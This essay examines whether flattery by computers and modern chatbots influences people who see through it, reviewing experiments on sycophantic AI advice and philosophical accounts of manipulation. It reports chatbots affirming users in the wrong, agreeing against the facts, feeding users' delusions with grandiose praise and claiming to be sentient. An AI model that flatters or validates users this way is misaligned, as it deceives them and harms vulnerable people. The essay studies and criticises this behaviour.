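The delayed choice raises a different problem, because after three days people may have remembered the compliment but forgotten why they had dismissed it. If so, the flattery influenced people who had once seen through it but no longer had its motive in mind when they chose. This could easily happen to a writer who dismisses a chatbot's praise on Monday and opens it again on Thursday without thinking about why it praised her. Her case would differ from John's, since he knows what Dan is doing at the moment he gives in.

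### Doubts about automatic attitudes

The leaflet experiments rely on the assumption that people can have separate automatic and considered attitudes to the same thing. In one of the most striking demonstrations of this, Rydell and colleagues (2006) described a person as behaving well while flashing negative words very briefly on a screen. Participants said they liked the person but appeared to dislike him on the Implicit Association Test, which infers attitudes from how quickly people sort words and pictures. As *Of Two Minds* recounts, Heycke and colleagues (2018) could not reproduce this split.

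In a related 2008 study, Ranganath and Nosek reported that people immediately extended their automatic attitudes about one individual to another, but took time to extend their considered attitudes. FORRT's replication database entry, *Implicit Attitude Generalization Occurs Immediately; Explicit Attitude Generalization Takes Time*, lists one attempt to repeat the study and marks it as failed. The replication's results resembled the original ones but did not meet the criterion the replicators had set in advance.

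Neither failure concerned flattery. The coupon result could be correct even if the theory behind it is wrong, because forgetting the store's motive would explain people's choices without assuming they held two attitudes. But the failures are a reason not to treat automatic attitudes as an established way for flattery to work on people who see through it. The coupon experiment needs repeating with a larger sample and with a group reminded of the store's motive just before they choose.

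### Fogg and Nass's flattering computer

Psychologists could make flattery much more transparent by using computers. A simple program that displays compliments at random cannot have any opinion of the person reading them, whereas the people running a shop may believe the compliments in its leaflet even though they have a motive to flatter.

In *Silicon sycophants*, Fogg and Nass (1997) asked 41 people to work with a computer on a shared task, which Miura and Nittono describe in *Effects of a computer's messages on the user's feeling and action selection* as a guessing game. The participant thought of an animal and answered the computer's yes-or-no questions until it made a guess. If it guessed wrong, the participant typed in a new question to help it improve. The researchers told some participants that the feedback was a real evaluation, and the computer then praised their questions. Others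 received praise that they knew had nothing to do with their work, and a third group received only generic feedback.

In a study by Fogg and Nass, people who knew that a computer's praise was empty still felt better than those who received generic feedback, and they thought more highly of the interaction and of the computer. Their reactions were similar to those of people who believed the praise was sincere. Fogg and Nass concluded that flattery from a computer can have the same general effects as flattery from a person.

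This looks like strong evidence for the manipulation view, because the participants knew they could learn nothing about their work from the praise. But they also rated their own performance more highly than people who received generic feedback did. They may have half believed the computer despite what the researchers had told them, or the praise may have put them in a good mood that made them judge themselves more generously. The result supports the manipulation view only if something like the second explanation is right, and the ratings alone do not favour either explanation.

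The similar results for sincere praise and flattery also don't rule out that sincere praise worked considerably better. With about 14 people in each group, a difference had to be slightly larger than one standard deviation, which would be a very large effect, for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

### Later tests of praise from computers

Miura and Nittono's second experiment, conducted in Japan, is a useful check because it used nearly the same game. The researchers first told participants that the computer was poorly trained and that its feedback would be random. Over twelve rounds, some participants then saw ten compliments and two criticisms, others saw two compliments and ten criticisms, and the rest saw no messages. The researchers recruited 60 students but excluded 10 who had given extreme answers.

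| Average result | Mostly praise | Mostly criticism | No messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calmness (3 to 12) | 8.59 | 7.31 | 7.25 |
| Liking for the computer (1 to 7) | 4.61 | 3.69 | 4.58 |
| Rating of own performance (1 to 10) | 4.51 | 3.46 | 4.19 |
| Extra animals they agreed to describe | 4.65 | 5.38 | 3.55 |

Praise made people calmer. They liked the critical computer least, but they liked the one that praised them no more than the one that showed no messages. The differences in how they rated themselves and in how much extra work they agreed to do for the computer were small enough to be due to chance.

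The calmness is some evidence that praise can change how people feel without changing what they believe, though the experiment was too small to exclude a modest change in beliefs. It also gives little support to the worry that such praise changes what people do. When asked afterwards how far the feedback had reflected their performance, participants who had seen messages averaged 4.92 on a ten-point scale, and those who had seen none averaged 4.60. The first average might suggest that many people had not accepted that the feedback was random, but the second is close to it, so the answers may reflect how people use a scale more than what they believed.

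In Miura and Nittono's first experiment, flattery seems to have backfired. Seventy-two students took a quiz on a computer, which praised some of them whether they were right or wrong. For example, it told them that they were doing better than average, or that a question they had missed was difficult. These students rated the computer as less responsible and sensible (3.52 out of 7) than did students who got no such comments (4.11). Some said the comments were hard to believe or had annoyed them, and the researchers suspected that they had taken the praise for sarcasm. This is roughly what we would expect on the deception view when nobody believes the flattery.

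A 2004 study by Johnson, Gardner and Wiles, described by Miura and Nittono, suggests that flattery by computers can also work on people who understand computers. In Fogg and Nass's game, people with more years of computer use felt better when the computer flattered them and rated its performance more highly, though they did not like the computer any better. However, someone can use a computer for years without knowing how it produces a compliment. In a 2008 study by Lee, flattery from an animated character made people like and trust the computer more, but it did not make them more likely to take its suggestions.

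These experiments suggest that a computer's praise affects people's mood more reliably than their behaviour. None establishes that praise changes the behaviour of people who have no false belief about the praise.

### Taking a computer's praise at face value

People may also not think about a computer's motives at all. In *Affective Feedback from Computers and its Effect on Perceived Ability and Affect*, Mishra (2006) repeated an earlier experiment on praise and blame, replacing the human evaluators with computers. When feedback comes from a person, people often consider what it implies. A student whose teacher praises her for solving an easy problem may suspect that he thinks she is not very bright. If he criticizes her for failing a hard one, she may conclude that he expected more of her.

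Mishra's participants did much less of this. They took the computer's feedback at "face value" and responded well even to praise for an easy task. In a later essay, *AI's Honey Trap*, Mishra compares this with the appeal of ChatGPT and other modern systems and argues that the human need for validation has not changed.

This result is often relevant to flattery, but it does not show that flattery works on people who see through it. The participants did not ask what the praise implied, so they may well have believed they had done a good job. If chatbot users behave the same way, flattery may deceive them more easily than it deceives people flattered by a human.

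In another experiment, reported in *Criticism or Praise* (Bracken, Jeffres and Neuendorf, 2004), a computer praised or criticized 134 people, either aloud or in writing. Those who read criticism reported more motivation and more confidence in their ability, and rated the computer as more intelligent. The researchers likened this to how people react to each other. The result fits the idea that criticism can imply high expectations, and it suggests that people do not always take a computer's words at face value.

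People do not treat computers exactly like other people. In *Media Inequality in Conversation*, Shechtman and Horowitz found that people behaved differently in a typed conversation depending on whether they thought their partner was a computer or a person. Findings about managers and shop assistants may therefore not apply to chatbots, even when the compliments are the same.

### Old programs and present chatbots

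The programs in these experiments chose from a short list of remarks and could not assess what a participant had written. Current chatbots can quote a line of dialogue from a user's story and explain why it works. Such praise should be more persuasive, and it will sometimes be correct.

Praise from current chatbots is harder to discount correctly than the praise in Fogg and Nass's experiment. Their participants could safely ignore it because the researchers had told them it was unrelated to their work. A writer who shows her story to a chatbot that she knows praises everyone can't safely ignore its praise, because it is still weak evidence of quality. If she discounts it too little, she will think her story is better than it is, even though she knows the chatbot flatters.

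The old experiments were also too short to show what happens over months of regular use. People might get bored of constant compliments, as they do with other repeated phrases, or come to rely on them. Even large, carefully repeated experiments of that length could not show which is more likely.

### How to rule out a false belief

A better experiment would make the praise completely uninformative and then check that people treated it that way. Suppose each participant draws a card before writing a short story. The card determines whether a chatbot will show her a warm compliment or a neutral message after she finishes, and she reads the exact words on the card before she starts. She has no reason to think that the compliment reflects the quality of her story or any interest in her.

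The researchers would then ask her to predict the score an independent editor will give the story, and pay her more the closer she comes, so that she has a reason to report what she really believes. They would also ask whether she thinks the chatbot likes her or takes an interest in her work. They should ask these questions on paper or on another computer. Miura and Nittono describe a 1994 experiment by Nass, Steuer and Tauber in which people rated a computer as friendlier and more competent when the computer itself asked for the rating, much as they might be polite to a person's face.

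Finally, each participant would choose whether the chatbot or a blunt human editor should read her next story, knowing that there is a prize for the greatest improvement. The prize matters because a writer who only wanted a pleasant evening would have a good reason to choose the chatbot. Half would choose immediately and the rest three days later. Some of those who waited would first receive a reminder of how they had drawn the card.

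| Result for writers who received the compliment | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| They predict higher scores and choose the chatbot more often | A false belief may explain their choice |
| They predict the same scores but choose the chatbot more often, even after a reminder | The compliment influences them without a false belief |
| They choose the chatbot more often only after a delay without a reminder | The compliment influences people who have lost sight of where it came from |
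| They make the same predictions and the same choices | Praise that people fully see through has little effect in a single session |

The experiment would have to be much larger than the earlier ones. If half of the writers who saw a neutral message chose the chatbot, the researchers would need nearly 400 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 60%. They would also need to show that the two groups' beliefs were close to equal, since a small study can easily miss a real difference.

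Suppose that the compliment influenced people's choices, even after a reminder, but that their beliefs were the same. A defender of the deception view could still say that these people half believed the compliment, without this affecting their predictions or their answers about the chatbot. But a belief that a person won't act on when money depends on it, and doesn't report when asked, is hard to distinguish from a warm feeling. The defender would then be using the word "belief" for what defenders of the manipulation view call the pleasure of approval.

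## Whether flattering chatbots distort users' judgments and choices

The experiments with older computers mostly tested compliments on their own. Current chatbots also give advice, so their flattery comes mixed with agreement, arguments and facts. Researchers have had thousands of people talk to such chatbots to test whether the conversations distort their judgment.

### What bypassing judgment predicts

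Influence bypasses someone's judgment when it changes what she thinks, feels or does other than through her assessment of reasons. If chatbot flattery works this way, it should influence people even when it gives them no information, and they should fail to correct for it even when they expect it.

Suppose the writer is inclined to send her story about the two sisters to a magazine and asks a chatbot whether she should. The chatbot agrees, but it would have agreed with any plan, so its answer is no evidence that this one is good. She may become more confident anyway because she doesn't realize that the chatbot agrees with everyone. In that case her judgment is working properly, but she has a false belief about what the chatbot's agreement is worth. The chatbot has bypassed her judgment only if she knows that it agrees with everyone and is still swayed.

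An experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations if it shows only that people grow more confident when a chatbot agrees with them. A little extra confidence is also reasonable if the chatbot sometimes disagrees.

### Advice about personal conflicts

Some of the strongest evidence of harm comes from *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, which Myra Cheng and colleagues published in *Science* in March 2026. They first tested 11 models on requests for personal advice and found that the models affirmed what users had done or were planning to do 49% more often than people did. They also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. Forum members had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but the models affirmed the posters' actions in 51% of cases on average.

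The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being in a conflict taken from the forum and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with an approving or disapproving chatbot. The table gives the differences between the two groups on seven-point scales.

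| Experiment | How much more "in the right" the approved group felt | How much less willing they were to repair the conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, reply in a warm or a neutral tone | 2.04 | 1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, reply said to come from a person or an AI | 1.53 | 1.03 |
| Own conflict, live chat | 1.04 | 0.49 |

Participants also wrote to the other person in the conflict. Of those who had received disapproving replies, 75% apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approving ones. Even so, participants rated the approving replies 9 to 15% higher in quality and were 13% more likely to say they would return for similar advice after receiving them.

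These are large effects, but they do not show that the approving replies bypassed anyone's judgment. The disapproving replies gave participants useful information, since they reflected what most people on the forum thought. The study also had no neutral group, and when the researchers tried neutral replies, people often took them for approval. We therefore cannot tell how much of the difference came from approval making people surer of themselves and how much from disapproval making them think again.

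Participants may also have reasoned normally from one-sided advice, since the approving replies mentioned the other person's point of view less often. Many participants described the approving chatbot as "objective", "fair" or "honest", and people who thought their adviser was objective were influenced more. They seem to have believed, falsely, that the chatbot's approval was impartial, which fits the view that flattery deceives.

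One result looks more like bypassing. Participants who thought an AI had written the reply trusted it less than those who thought a person had, but it influenced them just as much. Cheng and colleagues conclude that scepticism did not protect people. However, someone can know that a machine wrote a reply without knowing that it approves of nearly everyone. To test whether knowing this would protect people, the researchers would have had to tell participants how often the chatbot approves of people who are in the wrong.

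### Economic decisions

Conlon and Schwardmann got a quite different result when they tested whether AI advice pushes people further in the direction they already lean. Each of their 1,500 participants faced ten of 30 decision tasks, most of them for real money. In one task, participants had $3 and could send any part of it to a stranger. The stranger would receive double the amount sent, but there was a small chance that the money would be lost.

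Participants first said which way they were leaning. The researchers then randomly assigned them to decide without a chat, to talk to an ordinary chatbot for about three minutes, or to talk to one instructed to help them feel confident in their leaning.

The ordinary chatbot was clearly sycophantic. On average, 62% of the considerations it raised supported the way the user was leaning, and it tended to agree with users and flatter them in all 30 tasks. Yet talking to it brought the choices of people with opposite leanings closer together by 0.22 standard deviations, about a fifth of the 1.03 gap between those who had no chat. If users had taken the sycophancy at face value, their choices should have moved further apart. The chats also made people somewhat more accurate on tasks with a correct answer.

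Few experts expected this. Conlon and Schwardmann described the experiment to 249 researchers in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, and asked what would happen if the chatbot was sycophantic. Most (82.3%) predicted that people would move further apart. Conlon and Schwardmann had just asked them about sycophancy, which may have made the danger seem greater.

The more sycophantic chatbot was less helpful. About 77% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning, and it narrowed the gap by only 0.03 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Sycophancy therefore affects people's choices, but even the more sycophantic chatbot did not leave its users further apart than people who had no chat.

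This is good evidence that a sycophantic adviser can be better than none, but it doesn't show that the sycophancy was harmless. The experiment did not include an impartial chatbot, which might have closed more of the gap and made people more accurate. Moving closer together is also not always an improvement, because some choices, such as how much to give a stranger, have no correct answer. A generous person who becomes a little less generous after a chat has not clearly made a better choice.

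### Whether users discount flattery

Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people expect sycophancy from chatbots and correct for it. Suppose a chatbot has good reason to recommend sending a stranger $1.50, but shifts its advice by 40 cents towards whatever the user prefers. It recommends $1.90 to a user who wants to be generous and $1.10 to one who wants to keep most of the money. If both users know about this shift, the first subtracts 40 cents and the second adds 40 cents. Both arrive at $1.50, so the flattery makes no difference.

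Now suppose a new version of the chatbot shifts its advice by 80 cents, but the users still correct for only 40. The generous user hears $2.30 and settles on $1.90, while the other hears 70 cents and settles on $1.10. If they started at $3 and nothing, the chatbot has still brought them closer together, but not as close as before. A user who expected no flattery would not correct for it and would stay closer to where she started.

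If this is how people respond to chatbots, they treat flattery as they would advice from any source with a known bias. Their judgment would be working well, the opposite of what we would expect if flattery bypassed it. Two findings fit this idea. The more sycophantic chatbot led people to converge less, and people who used AI at least once a week converged more than those who used it less often, perhaps because they had learned what to expect.

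But Conlon and Schwardmann did not measure whether users corrected for flattery. Frequent users may be better at getting useful information from a chatbot. People's choices may also have converged because the chatbot told them things they had not thought of, and this outweighed its bias. Choices converged more in conversations where the chatbot gave more objective facts, which we would expect whether or not users discounted its flattery. Researchers could test for this correction more directly by asking each user to guess what the chatbot would have told someone with the opposite leaning. Users who correct for its bias should guess fairly well.

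Some users notice flattery. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* examined 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Users described spotting stock phrases of praise, submitting bad business ideas on purpose, and asking other models the same question. One had learned to skip the compliments and look for where the actual content started. This discounts the praise, but it doesn't reveal the main objection to a plan if the chatbot has left it out.

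Users can also discount flattery too late. ChatGPT's praise had made another user sure that a project would succeed, and the user lost all motivation on realizing that the praise was worth little. Someone who had stopped talking to AI about personal matters warned that lonely people start to accept its flattery and may come to value it. That sounds like the writer who sees through the empty warmth of reply D, but it is a single comment. Forum comments cannot establish how many users discount flattery, because people who complain about it online have already noticed it.

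People seem to discount agreement more readily when they can catch the chatbot in a factual mistake, which a writer asking about her plot can't do. In *Flattering to Deceive* (2024), an experiment with 100 people, those whose chatbot went along with factual errors relied on it only 58% of the time and trusted it less afterwards, while those who used an ordinary version came to trust it more.

Users may find it harder to discount flattery when a chatbot repeatedly confirms their ideas. United Nations University's *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket* describes a mathematical model of someone who updates her beliefs perfectly rationally. She mentions a hunch, the chatbot affirms it, and she returns with a bolder version, which it also affirms. In the model, even she can end up with a delusion. The model does not show how often this happens to real people, but Conlon and Schwardmann's three-minute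 conversations were too short to rule it out.

Selective evidence can cause a similar problem without praise. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) had 557 people try to discover a hidden rule. They compared an ordinary chatbot with feedback that confirmed people's guesses and feedback that could disprove them. According to Conlon and Schwardmann, the results suggest that using AI may strengthen confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. Someone who does not know that the evidence was chosen to fit her guess can become too confident even if she reasons well.

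### Political opinions and email drafts

Political opinions seem easier to sway than economic choices, at least when researchers instruct the chatbot to flatter users. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Increases Attitude Extremity and Overconfidence*, ran three experiments with 3,285 people on four political topics. Chatbots instructed to validate users made their views more extreme and more certain, according to Particle.news' *New Studies Find Sycophantic Chatbots Boost User Certainty as Disempowerment Cases Rise*. Conlon and Schwardmann add that the standard models in these experiments did not change people's attitudes.

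People who talked to the validating chatbots also rated themselves more highly on traits such as intelligence and empathy, as we would expect if flattery gives people false beliefs about themselves. PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* quotes the researchers on people's "blindness to sycophantic AI". If they are right, many users fail to discount flattery because they do not notice it.

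In another experiment on opinions, sycophancy made little difference. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, had 200 people discuss three policies, such as a four-day working week, with one of four versions of the same model. One version was told to put accuracy first, one to be gently agreeable, and one to agree even at the expense of the facts, while the fourth was left unchanged. In a separate test, a simulated user repeatedly pushed each version to accept wrong answers. By the end, the accuracy-first version was still right 81.9% of the time, compared with 8.7% for the most sycophantic version.

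Despite this large difference, people changed their opinions in roughly 37% of discussions with either version. The accurate version did make people less confident in 13.9% of discussions, compared with 3.6% for the unmodified model. The statistical evidence for this is weaker, but it suggests a harm of flattery that is easy to overlook, which is that users of an agreeable chatbot may keep their original opinions and miss reasonable doubts about them.

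Naveed and Fain also asked 198 people to write two emails and revise them with feedback from one of the four versions. Of these experiments, this one is closest to the case of the writer who shows a chatbot her story. On a scale from 0 to 5, the emails improved by 0.34 points with the accurate version and 0.24 with the most sycophantic, and their final quality did not differ significantly. But the emails were simple complaints, about noisy neighbours and the wrong headphones, which are easier to fix without frank criticism than a story whose plot does not work. They were also graded by an AI model.

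Users in the discussions found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the others, but they did not rate the sycophantic versions higher than the unmodified model. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants even found the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and enjoyable than the ordinary one. Cheng and colleagues' participants preferred approval, but the only alternative they were offered was disapproval. These results suggest that people dislike being challenged more than they want extra flattery.

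### Three weeks with an affirming chatbot

A single conversation may not show what happens when someone confides in a chatbot regularly. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Some had 12 conversations with an affirming, neutral or challenging chatbot about personal matters, such as ending a friendship or neglecting their sleep. The rest had no chatbot.

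The affirming chatbot slightly lowered participants' satisfaction with their real-world social interactions, which they rated 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 among those who had the neutral chatbot. They did not spend less time with other people. The two groups also did not differ significantly in how well they felt other people understood them, how humble they were about their own opinions, or how they thought they compared with the average person. The last result contrasts with the inflated self-ratings that Rathje and colleagues found.

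Of the effects found in these experiments, the fall in satisfaction with the people participants knew is the best candidate for one that bypassed judgment. The affirming chatbot had not given participants a reason to be less satisfied with them. People who used it felt almost as well understood by the chatbot as by other people, and Ibrahim and colleagues link their lower satisfaction to this. Ordinary company may have seemed worse by comparison.

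But the effect may still depend on a false belief, since participants may have thought the chatbot really understood them. The effect is also small, and the researchers had registered this measure in advance as exploratory rather than as a main test. In a separate experiment, 592 people talked to an affirming or neutral chatbot and then thought about discussing the same problem with someone close to them. Those who talked to the affirming chatbot expected to need slightly more effort to make that person understand.

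Of 500 people who tried all three kinds of chatbot, 54.6% most wanted to continue with the affirming one. They were especially likely to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but no more likely than people who chose another chatbot to say that their choice gave the most useful advice. The researchers did not ask beforehand whether people wanted comfort or a better decision, so it is unclear whether choosing the affirming chatbot was a mistake.

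### Chat logs from users with delusions

Experiments like these cannot ethically try to cause serious harm, so evidence of the worst cases comes from people who have already suffered it. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) studied conversations from 19 users who reported psychological harm from chatbots. All the logs showed signs of delusion, a fixed belief held despite evidence against it. For example, some users believed they had discovered faster-than-light travel, and others believed the chatbot was conscious. One user died by suicide while messaging with a chatbot.

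The logs contain a lot of flattery. The researchers used an AI model to label the 391,562 messages, and it labeled 37.5% of the chatbots' messages as ascribing grand significance to the user or the user's ideas. One chatbot described an idea as the kind that becomes intellectual property worth billions of dollars. The researchers say in one place that more than 70% of chatbot messages showed some sign of sycophancy, and in another that more than 80% did. Both figures include messages that only summarized what the user had said, which is not flattery.

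These cases cannot show how often flattery leads to delusions. The researchers found their participants through a support group, publicity and referrals, and they left out logs that showed no delusions. They did not compare the logs with those of ordinary users, who may have received just as much flattery without harm. It is also unclear whether flattery strengthened the delusions or users with grand theories drew more flattery from the chatbot. Conversations went on more than twice as long after messages that expressed romantic interest, but a user's attachment to the chatbot could explain both.

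In the logs, chatbots sometimes praise and encourage people who badly need someone to disagree with them. This is compatible with Conlon and Schwardmann's reassuring average. If flattery seriously harmed one user in 10,000, an experiment with 1,500 people would probably include no such case, but there would be 100,000 among the billion people who use ChatGPT each week.

The logs are less helpful for deciding whether flattery bypasses judgment, because they contain so many false beliefs. In 18 of the 19 logs, the chatbot claimed to have feelings or otherwise presented itself as sentient, and chatbots sometimes dismissed evidence against the user's beliefs. Someone who trusts such a chatbot may be badly deceived as well as flattered.

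### Why the findings differ

The studies disagree less than their headlines suggest, because they compared flattering chatbots with different alternatives. Cheng and colleagues compared approval with disapproval, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared a sycophantic chatbot with no chatbot. Both findings could be true of the same chatbot, since a person who talks to it may decide better than she would have alone but worse than if she had heard frank criticism.

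In a further experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 1,099 people talked to either an affirming or a neutral chatbot about interpersonal conflicts. After one conversation, those with the affirming chatbot were no more inclined to blame the other person and no less able to take that person's perspective. The researchers measured different outcomes from Cheng and colleagues, so this is not a failed replication. Still, the result suggests that much of the large effect in the earlier experiments may have come from the disapproving replies used as a comparison.

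The subject also matters. In an economic task, the chatbot has a full description of the problem and can add facts the user has overlooked. When someone describes a quarrel, the chatbot has only that person's account, so it has much less information with which to correct any errors. People also want to believe that they behaved well, whereas few care whether they got a tax calculation right. Conlon and Schwardmann found no significant difference between their moral and non-moral tasks, but dividing a few dollars with a stranger is much less personal than fighting with a sister. They accept that flattery may do more harm when people's self-image is at stake.

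Finally, some studies measured attitudes and others measured choices. Telling a researcher that one would not apologize has no consequences, and a person might feel differently the next morning. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants usually had money at stake, which gave them a reason to take opposing arguments seriously. Stated attitudes may therefore exaggerate the effect of flattery on behaviour. But many important decisions bring no immediate reward for being right, and a person who feels wronged may never check whether that feeling is justified.

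### Praise apart from agreement

Most of these experiments varied how much a chatbot agreed with people or took their side, and any praise came along with that. The results are therefore better evidence about agreement than about flattery in the form of praise.

Studies that looked at warmth or praise separately found that it had little effect on people's conclusions. Cheng and colleagues compared replies written in a warm, human-like style with replies in a neutral, machine-like one, and found no significant difference in whether people felt they were in the right or wanted to repair the conflict. Conlon and Schwardmann rated the flattery, agreement and supporting arguments in each conversation, and flattery was the weakest predictor of what people chose. They also found no sign that a supportive chatbot made criticism easier to accept. Both of these findings are only correlations, because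 the researchers did not vary flattery by itself.

Sun and Wang (2025) did vary praise and agreement independently in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*. They had 224 people discuss self-driving cars with a chatbot that either complimented them or stayed neutral in tone, and either adopted their opinion or kept giving both sides. Participants then rated how authentic the chatbot seemed on a seven-point scale.

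| | Adopts the user's opinion | Keeps giving both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Pays compliments | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Neutral tone | 4.09 | 3.71 |

In Sun and Wang's study, users found the chatbot least authentic when it both praised them and changed its opinion to match theirs, and this reduced their trust in it. Many of these users were sceptical, and one compared the chatbot to a "yes man". When it agreed without complimenting them, users were more likely to take the agreement as genuine. One participant thought the chatbot had agreed because he was making good points, but Sun and Wang had instructed it to agree with whatever he believed.

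This suggests that people discount agreement when obvious praise makes them suspicious, and that quiet agreement may mislead them more. Compliments made the chatbot feel more like a social companion, which was associated with greater trust, but participants' views on self-driving cars did not change significantly overall. The experiment was a weak test of praise because participants hardly noticed it. They rated the complimentary chatbot 4.97 out of 7 for qualities such as warmth and friendliness, and the neutral one 4.81.

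Praise and warmth may affect whether people return to a chatbot more than they affect people's judgment. In the experiments by Rathje and colleagues, validation explained why people enjoyed the conversations, and those who chose Ibrahim and colleagues' affirming chatbot did so largely because they felt understood. A writer might therefore judge her story sensibly after a flattering chat but still show her next one to the chatbot instead of a blunt friend. None of these experiments offered a human critic as the alternative, so we do not know how often flattery leads people to give up a better critic.

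## What is wrong with flattery that causes no false belief

In 1996 Noggle asked what makes non-deceptive manipulation wrong, if deceptive manipulation is wrong because it deceives. The same question arises about flattery in Reply D, where the writer enjoys a chatbot's empty warmth even though she knows it praises everyone.

To make the test strict, suppose she believes nothing false about her story, the chatbot or the company behind it. She returns to the chatbot with her next story, and this does no measurable harm. In one version of the case, she wants a pleasant evening and gets it. In another, she wants to improve and has a blunt friend who would have helped more, but by luck the story turns out just as well.

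An objection to reply D could be mild. Philosophers call an act *pro tanto* wrong if there is a moral reason against it, even when stronger reasons outweigh that one. Someone who misses lunch with a friend to drive an injured stranger to hospital does the right thing, but she still owes the friend an explanation. The question is whether reply D is even *pro tanto* wrong.

Flattery that does no harm may still be wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, few if any philosophers hold that manipulation is wrong only when it harms its target, because people also object to manipulation that is meant to help them and does.

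### Whether it undermines autonomy

A common answer is that manipulation undermines autonomy, a person's ability to run her life by her own judgment and values. Sunstein (2025), in *Evaluating Manipulation*, treats manipulation, lies and paternalistic coercion as wrong for similar reasons: they deprive people of agency, insult their dignity, and displace their choices about their own lives.

The philosopher Sarah Buss doubts that autonomy explains much here. In the Encyclopedia's account, her argument has two parts. First, manipulators do not take away a person's ability to choose, and they usually depend on it. The chatbot, for example, cannot make the writer come back. Second, Buss denies that an autonomous person would refuse to be manipulated. She considers manipulation and deception "often quite benign and even valuable", and her main example is romantic love, which may even require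 some manipulation. People who are courting choose compliments for their effect, and few would want the other person to stop.

Defenders of autonomy can reply that autonomy includes the ability to achieve one's chosen aims, and that faulty emotions or pressure can prevent this even when the choice remains one's own. They can also say that manipulation an autonomous person would welcome is not wrongful. Martin and Strudler, in *Much Ado About Truth*, also disagree with Buss about how much autonomy explains, though their subject is seduction and deception.

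According to the first reply, the writer who wants to improve has a modest complaint, because the chatbot's warmth drew her away from that aim. The writer who wanted a pleasant evening has no complaint, since she did what she set out to do.

Autonomy may not be the whole explanation. In one of the Encyclopedia's examples, Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and Irving manipulates her into keeping to her decision. He has supported her autonomy, but it still seems that another way would have been better. A defender of the autonomy explanation could answer that Irving undermined her autonomy for a moment to protect it in the long run.

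### Levers and borrowed agency

Claudia Mills faults manipulators for treating reasons "not as logical justifiers but as causal levers", so that a bad reason will do as well as a good one if it moves the person. This criticism seems to fit reply D. If the company's training favoured warmth because people rated it highly, it would have favoured anything else that people rated as highly. The writer can object to a company treating her this way even though she knows about it.

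Ordinary kindness is a problem here, as it is for the broadest definitions of manipulation, because a friend who hugs a disappointed writer is not offering her an argument either. The Encyclopedia warns that if we use Kant's very intellectual idea of a rational agent to explain the wrong, we may have to condemn every appeal to emotion. Mills also says that manipulators disguise bad reasons as good ones. In reply D the disguise has failed, so Mills's account explains what is wrong with trying to manipulate the writer better than what is wrong with the result.

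Massimo Renzo's account does not imply that the hug is wrong. He thinks that manipulators use a person's reasoning for their own ends. They intentionally interfere with her efforts to respond to her reasons, so that she either fails to do what she has reason to do or does it for the wrong reason. The second possibility need not involve any harm. Suppose the writer has good reason to finish her next story but finishes it only to get more praise. If the company designed the chatbot to have this effect, it has used her ambition to keep her as a customer.

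This complaint is reasonable, but it does not apply to every version of reply D. The writer who wants a pleasant evening responds well to her reasons, and the company's profit from her enjoyment is no more sinister than a café's profit from a friendly waiter. Renzo also requires an intention to interfere, so his account does not cover a company whose chatbot learned to flatter by accident.

Good intentions might not excuse a company either. Renzo argues that someone who manipulates you for your own good still imposes an end on you, because they do not leave you free to decide whether and how to pursue it. A company that only wanted to cheer up lonely people could be at fault for steering them towards cheerfulness without asking.

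### Whether the wrong is a mistake

In his 2025 book, Noggle proposes the simpler explanation that manipulation is bad because mistakes are bad. The writer who wants to improve makes a mistake when she chooses her critic because she enjoys the feedback. It is still a mistake if the story turns out well, just as driving through a red light is a mistake even if nobody is coming.

Noggle's explanation helps us judge how serious a complaint is, since giving up honest criticism for ten years is a much larger mistake than showing one story to the wrong reader. It also explains why the writer who wanted a pleasant evening has no complaint.

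The Encyclopedia notes that people often experience manipulation as a violation, and that "mistake" seems too mild a word for that. It also reports that Cohen and others question whether mistakes are bad in a way that could explain a moral wrong. Suppose the writer had two friends and picked the gentler one because she misremembered which was strict. She would have made much the same mistake, but she would have nobody to resent. So the badness of mistakes seems to be only part of the answer, and the rest seems to concern whoever caused the mistake and how much they cared about causing it.

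### Pleasure in place of the good

Ancient writers condemned flattery itself, without a general theory of manipulation. In Plato's *Gorgias* (trans. W. R. M. Lamb, 1925), Socrates calls flattery a disgrace because it "aims at the pleasant and ignores the best". His example is cookery passed off as medicine. The cook seems to know which foods are good for people but knows only which ones they like. Socrates adds that flattery is not an art, because the flatterer cannot explain why his methods work.

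Training a chatbot on users' ratings is rather like this, since ratings record what people liked, which is not always what helped them. But much of the charge does not apply to reply D, because the writer knows that she is getting cookery and not medicine, and there is nothing disgraceful about a pastry cook who sells cakes as cakes.

Later in the dialogue, Plato has Socrates define flattery without mentioning disguise, as any activity that aims at pleasure "without any consideration of good and evil". Reply D fits this definition, but so do the cakes. Most people today think better of harmless pleasure than Plato did, so they would need a further reason to object to either.

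One possible reason is that a chatbot does the jobs of both the cook and the doctor. It might tell the writer one day how lovely it is that she writes, and the next day explain quite competently what is wrong with her contract. She has to keep track of which job it is doing. In reply D she manages this, so her remaining complaint is that the company has left this work to her.

### Counterfeit friendship

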